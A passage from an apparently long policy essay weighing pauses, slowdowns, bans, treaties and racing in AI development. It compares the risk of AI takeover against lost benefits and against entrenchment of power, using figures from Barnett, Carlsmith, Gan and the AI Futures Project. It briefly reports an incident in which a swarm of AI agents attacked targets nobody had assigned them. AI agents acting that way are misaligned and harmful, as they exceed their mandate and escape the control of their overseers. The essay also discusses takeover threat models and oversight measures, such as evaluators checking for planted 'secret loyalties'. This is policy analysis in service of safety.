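An AGI could enforce a law for that long, as in the scheme Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman described, but a government that obeyed its own ban on AGI would not have one. A government that kept AGI for itself and denied it to everyone else could make the ban permanent, but that would be entrenched power, and technology would not necessarily stagnate under it.

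Bans that last a century are therefore a more realistic danger than bans that never end. Suppose a pause has a 30% chance of turning into a century-long ban, with the same 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. The expected loss is about 2.9%, which nearly cancels the benefit of cutting AI risk from 10% to 7%, unless the extra years also make AI safer.

Governments can reduce the danger of never getting AI's lasting benefits by slowing development without banning it. *Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI* argues that ordinary regulation and economic measures can slow AI without international consensus, whereas a long moratorium would need unprecedented cooperation. A slowdown still delays the benefits, but development continues, so nobody has to decide to restart it.

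### Judging AI by ordinary costs and benefits

All these calculations depend on predictions about the distant future. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, published on 26 January 2026, Matthew Barnett argues for leaving such predictions out. He points out that experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, so nobody can credibly claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions. He thinks governments should judge AI as they judge other policies, mainly by the effects they can predict. He thinks these are faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products.

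Barnett would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one point. Counting only the lives of people now alive gives the same answers. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a one-year delay loses at most 62 million lives, while a ten-point cut saves 800 million out of eight billion in expectation. A ten-year delay loses up to 620 million lives (Barnett says nearly a billion), while a one-point cut saves only 80 million. By this count, delay is worthwhile if each year lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

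Barnett favors acceleration because he thinks the risk of extinction from AI is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. He argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems they found. A commenter, titotal, agreed that people learn to adapt to technology as it spreads, but said this is harder when change is very fast. Learning from use also requires that the first serious failure be survivable. This was true of aircraft, but people who fear an AI takeover dispute that it would be true of AI.

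Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, objected that Barnett could not call the long-term harms unknowable while treating the benefits as guaranteed. Guthmann recalled that new drugs take at least seven years to win approval, so AGI in 2030 might have little effect on medicine before the early 2040s. This makes the size and timing of the benefits less certain, but delay could still do harm, because starting a year later could push back every later step by a year.

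Vasco Grilo, who broadly agreed with Barnett, suggested that how far ahead people can predict depends on how much the world changes, not on how many years pass. If growth became ten times faster, people might be able to predict only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. This undermines Barnett's method, because the acceleration he wants would make even the short-term effects of AI hard to predict.

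Some commenters looked for a way to get the benefits with less danger. Guy Raveh suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models. Barnett replied that better research tools are not enough. He argued that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they also needed large plants to liquefy helium. He expects most of the benefit to come from general-purpose AI workers that can build such industries, and thinks the same abilities make them dangerous. If he is right, slowing the riskiest systems would also delay the largest benefits.

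Barnett also says that advocates of delay must show that it would have a permanent and predictable effect. Preventing an AI takeover now, for example, might only postpone the loss of human control. David Denkenberger replied that prevention would still matter in the long term unless humans were certain to lose control eventually. If they had a 1% chance of keeping control for good, preventing a takeover would secure 1% of the difference in value between a future with human control and one without it. Toby Tremlett added that someone could use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could maintain their own power plants, in which case no AI civilisation would replace humanity.

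Barnett's demand for predictability is reasonable, and it counts against detailed claims about which values will prevail in a million years. But it doesn't justify comparing only deaths from AI with deaths from disease. If medicine lets people alive today survive for centuries, they could spend those centuries under a ruler whom nobody can remove. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis has to include that possibility, because it would harm the same people who would benefit from the cures.

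### When the benefits should change the pace

For someone who counts only people now alive, the benefits justify moving faster if each year of delay would cut the risk of extinction by less than about 0.8 percentage points and a faster transition would leave people equally free and secure. If AI could eventually prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.4 points. It would fall further if a fast transition raised the risk of lasting tyranny, and rise if enforcing a delay raised the risk of tyranny.

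For someone who counts future generations, the earlier timing rule for P and K still applies, but the risk of waiting includes the chance of never resuming as well as the background risk. Suppose a two-year delay has a 1% chance of becoming permanent and adds 0.2% in background risk. If the delay raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%, the relative gain is 1.1%, slightly less than the combined risk of 1.2%, so the delay is not quite worthwhile. It becomes worthwhile if it also gives legislatures time to pass safeguards that make the whole future 0.5% better.

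Some benefits should not affect the choice of how fast to develop AI. If hospitals can keep using existing AI systems during a pause on more powerful ones, the pause doesn't delay the cures that the existing systems make possible. Better institutions are also no reason to hurry or to wait if people would build the same ones at either speed.

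## Which policy recommendations reverse, and which do not

In 2026, people inside the AI industry made several proposals for slowing AI. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable models, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they don't ask for the slowdown itself.

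Carlsmith had argued in March for having this option, which he calls "building the brakes". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he estimates that delay is worthwhile if each year cuts the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whether one counts humanity's survival or only people now alive. He thinks the first few years would easily achieve this. But he criticises advocates who would pause even if the risk were 1% or less, or demand something like a formal proof of safety before resuming.

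In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, turned the employees' request into possible rules for American companies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options:

- A temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers and so have none left for training new models.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would publish the safety research, so anyone who used this share to improve capabilities would be helping competitors.
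- A lag on AI that does AI research. Companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government would keep it below a limit such as 1% a month.

The group considers the risk cap the best of these if a government can carry it out well. The group says it focuses on existential risk, and it mentions misuse and job losses only in a note. Its longer-term plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, begins with an international agreement under which all AI research would be public. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", meant to address the danger that countries would rush ahead with idle computing power if the agreement collapsed.

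*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had given them, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

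In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns this plan into principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

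Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add at most 12 weeks in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

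### What pacing might achieve

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how much a delay could reduce the risk of AI takeover. Gan asks whether a government could keep the monthly risk under a limit while also meeting a deadline for each advance, so that a rival doesn't overtake it. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of takeover, and Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project. The deadline allows 12 more months.

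At each moment, the danger is

(danger of running the current model + danger of building a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company spent all its computing power on safety, this would take about 17 months. It has 30 months altogether, so no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

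Gan's solution is for the company to first spend a year using all its computing power for safety research. That power quadruples during the year, so the company can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Every advance arrives exactly a year late. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the risk of takeover is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years, because the company serves nobody until month 30.

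Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that pacing could cut the risk to about 40%. The 8% is therefore not independent evidence that pacing works. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules, that their computing power keeps growing, and that the danger ends when the final system is complete. The model includes the rival only as a deadline. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that what researchers learn from weak models still protects people from strong ones. If half of this knowledge became useless as models grew stronger, the plan would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

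Pacing can also raise the risk of takeover, even if it has no effect on tyranny or values. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares of computing power that delayed the final system by a year would raise that risk by 5.4 percentage points, because companies would spend longer running dangerous models. A 21-month lag on the models used for research would raise it by 16.8 points.

Gan counts the lost services as a harm to customers, but they also affect who holds power. The stricter version of the plan would give AI companies exclusive use of increasingly capable systems for 30 months, and the looser version for only 7.5. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the risk of takeover is 2% under the stricter version and 8% under the looser one. Someone who counts only takeover should therefore prefer the stricter version. But the looser version is better if the additional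 months of exclusive access would lower K, the value of the future without a takeover, by more than about 6%.

### How much value pacing could lose

In the AI Futures Project's example, pacing cuts the risk of takeover from 75% to about 40%, so the chance of avoiding it rises from 25% to about 60%. Under the reversal condition given earlier, K would have to fall by more than about 58% for pacing to do more harm than good. When a slowdown cut the risk from 10% to 7%, a 3.2% fall in K was enough to cancel the benefit.

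A 58% fall is very large. In the invented example where K was 0.50, it would reduce K to 0.21, which is about the value K would have if a small group held entrenched power in every surviving future. But many people think the risk of takeover is far below 75%. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put it at 25% and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The next table assumes that pacing cuts each of these risks by the same proportion.

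| Risk of takeover at full speed | Risk with pacing | Fall in K that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 58% |
| 25% | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 2.4% |

People who disagree about the risk of takeover should therefore also disagree about how much political damage to accept in order to reduce it.

All these figures are for takeover, which people might survive. If a quarter of takeovers killed everyone, as Greenblatt guesses, the risk of extinction in the AI Futures Project's example would fall from about 19% to 10%. The chance of survival would therefore rise from about 81% to 90%, while the chance of avoiding takeover would more than double. If the future after a takeover would have little value even if people survived, counting only extinction greatly understates the case for pacing.

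### Six policies

The table shows what someone who counts only extinction would conclude about each policy, and the conditions under which counting other effects as well would reverse that conclusion.

| Policy | Verdict counting only extinction | Outcome that could reverse it | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development, then a pause before deployment | For, if safety research speeds up once the system exists | Insiders entrench their power | Insiders can use the system during the pause, and outsiders can't check them |
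| Slowdown by one country | For, while it stays ahead of less careful rivals | A rival imposes permanent authoritarian rule | The slowdown outlasts the lead, and the rival keeps going |
| Treaty with strong enforcement | For, if countries obey it | Permanent global tyranny | The enforcers also control the best AI, or keep their powers indefinitely |
| One centralised project | For, if it ends the race | The project's leaders entrench their power | No other institution can inspect or stop the project |
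| Racing to preserve a democratic lead | Against, unless the rival would be much less careful | A rival imposes permanent authoritarian rule | Speed decides who wins, and the winner stays democratic |
| Indefinite ban | For, until other dangers outweigh the danger from AI | Permanent stagnation, or tyranny to enforce the ban | Governments never lift the ban, or can enforce it only through extreme surveillance |

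A pause before deployment might cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 10%. It would then do more good than harm unless it lowered K by more than 11%. The pause would lose its benefit if it made a coup that destroyed nearly all of the future's value about 11 percentage points more likely. That is a large increase, but insiders also have their best opportunity for a coup during the pause.

The nine-month lag would have the opposite effect on access. It restricts how companies use their own new models but lets them sell those models immediately. The AI Futures Project expects that the public would often get a model before its developer could use it for AI research. Amodei's waiting period works the same way, though it is much shorter. A lag therefore slows AI down and is less likely to entrench power than a pause in deployment. It might also slow safety research, so the AI Futures Project would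 ideally exempt safety research, provided companies couldn't abuse the exemption.

#### Slowing down or racing

How long one country can slow down without being overtaken depends on its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by using American algorithms and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. If Chinese companies depend on distillation less than the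 AI Futures Project thinks, a year-long halt would be too long.

The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The government would need to know how far China has got, which could be difficult if progress is fast and secret. But American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so racing might only produce better models for China to steal. If they improved their security during a slowdown, the United States could end up with a larger lead in the areas that matter most.

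Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders will shape the rules for its use. The same reversal condition shows when this justifies racing. Suppose a future under the democracy's rival would be worth nothing, and racing would guarantee that the democracy finishes first. In the example with a 75% risk of takeover at full speed, racing is better only if pacing would reduce the democracy's chance of finishing first to below 42%. If the rival's future would be worth half as much as the democracy's, pacing is better even if it guarantees that the democracy loses.

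If the risk is instead 10% for racing and 7% for slowing down, racing is right if slowing down would reduce the democracy's chance of finishing first to below 97%, or to below about 94% if the rival's future is worth half as much as the democracy's. So a government could justify racing if it thought takeover unlikely and rule by its rival terrible, but racing would be much harder to justify if it accepted the AI Futures Project's figures.

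#### Agreements and centralised projects

An international agreement could gain more time, perhaps years or even decades, because rivals would slow down too. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety but also to keep it behind. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei's September essay urges Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

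China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, ABC News reports. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the most advanced computing power. President Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins."

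Lee's question also bears on the danger of tyranny or war. China has less reason to keep an agreement that leaves it permanently behind, so enforcing one would take more coercion, which increases that danger. Cooperation on smaller matters may be easier. Amodei notes that the White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which needs no powerful enforcer.

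Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres in places that others could attack if the agreement broke down. This would spread the power to enforce a treaty among several countries instead of giving it to one authority. But it would also make war more likely if one side wrongly thought the other was cheating. Counting the risk of civilisational collapse could therefore reverse the verdict on this kind of treaty, even if counting the risk of tyranny did not.

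A treaty could also be followed by a rush to use idle computing power, as the AI Futures Project fears. Gan's model suggests that this need not increase the risk. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk of takeover by 4.7 percentage points, because the company would pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A pause that began after about 13 months would raise the risk. This result assumes that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's ζ is 1, and if it were higher, an early pause could also be harmful.

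One way to enforce an agreement is to merge the main developers into a single project. If the only alternative were developing AI at full speed, a single project might be worth a very large risk of entrenched power. But governments have other ways to slow down. Suppose minimum shares of computing power would cut the risk of takeover from 75% to 40%, and a single project would cut it to 38%. The single project is then better only if its K is no more than 3.2% lower than under minimum shares. The 58% threshold applies only when the alternative is to do nothing.

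The same is true of an indefinite ban. Suppose a ban would prevent takeover and never end, and there are no other dangers. The ban is better than full speed with a 75% risk of takeover if permanent stagnation is worth more than 25% of a successful transition to advanced AI. It is better than pacing that leaves a 40% risk only if stagnation is worth more than 60% of a successful transition. If the risk at full speed is only 10%, stagnation has to be worth more than 90% of a successful transition for the ban to be better than full speed.

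Carlsmith thinks that never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that any ban could hold permanently. If he is right, the likelihood that somebody will break a ban is a stronger reason to oppose it than the risk of stagnation. Governments would then need to use the time gained by a ban for safety research, as they would during a shorter pause.

### Measures that hold up under most assumptions

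Some measures would make takeover less likely and also help prevent people from entrenching their power. Outside evaluators could do both if their job is broad enough. Amodei wants them to report incidents, check that companies keep their safety commitments, and help assess both the finished models and how companies train them. To protect against a coup, they would also need to check who can give a system instructions and whether anyone has planted a secret loyalty in it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

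Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies design their own supervision. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but says Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them if they got in its way. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens banks with huge fines.

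He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees around them, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earned the same, the money would come from people with a large stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen auditing Enron. He also quotes a critic who says METR, Amodei's example of an evaluator, has too few staff, is not independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

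These are good objections to voluntary evaluation, but most of them have remedies. A law could guarantee access, fund the work through a levy on all developers, and require evaluators to wait several years before taking a job in the industry. But these remedies give the government more power, which is a problem if one fears abuse by officials more than abuse by companies.

The AI Futures Project faces the same problem with its preferred option. A cap on risk depends on assessors' judgment, so a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked, and it would be hard to prove that an assessor was biased. Minimum shares of computing power apply equally to every company, and cheating is easier to detect. They are less effective against takeover because most of the time they gain comes early, when systems are weaker and time is less valuable. Someone who counts only existential risk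 from AI and trusts the government to measure it should prefer the cap, but a person who also worries about political abuse might reasonably prefer the cruder minimum shares.

Expiry clauses guard against both an endless pause and an enforcer that never gives up its powers. Carlsmith recommends them for international institutions. One objection is that governments often renew emergency powers routinely. Another is that a known end date gives companies a reason to stockpile chips and prepare for a rush. Legislators can reduce the second problem by letting the enforcer's special powers expire while ordinary safety standards remain in force. Carlsmith also prefers standards at each new level of capability over a single pause followed by an unrestricted race.

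Dividing authority makes it harder for any one group to take control. One body could set the limits, another could inspect data centres, and courts could hear complaints about both. The AI Futures Project would average the risk estimates of several independent assessors, which would make it less useful to bribe or threaten any one of them. But divided authority can be slow in an emergency, and every additional body that sees a company's secrets could leak them.

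If several bodies must agree on whether to extend or lift a pause, the policy needs a default for when they disagree. Ending the pause by default protects against stagnation, while continuing it protects better against takeover. The right default therefore depends on the same estimate of takeover risk as the choice between racing and slowing down.

Preparing for a slowdown is useful even to people who disagree about whether to slow down now. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to pace development, but that practice would make pacing cheaper and more effective. It recommends a trial in which companies devote 5% to 20% of their computing power to published safety research. The trial would produce some safety research whether or not a larger slowdown followed, and would show how much companies could publish without revealing valuable secrets.

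*Pacing the Frontier* calls for international preparation of this kind. The main objection is that tools for monitoring computing power could also help a government control its citizens or its competitors. Tools that reveal only how much computing power a company uses for training would be harder to abuse than tools that reveal what its customers ask. Governments can develop the less intrusive tools first and decide who may operate them before an emergency, when any limits on their use would look like an obstacle.
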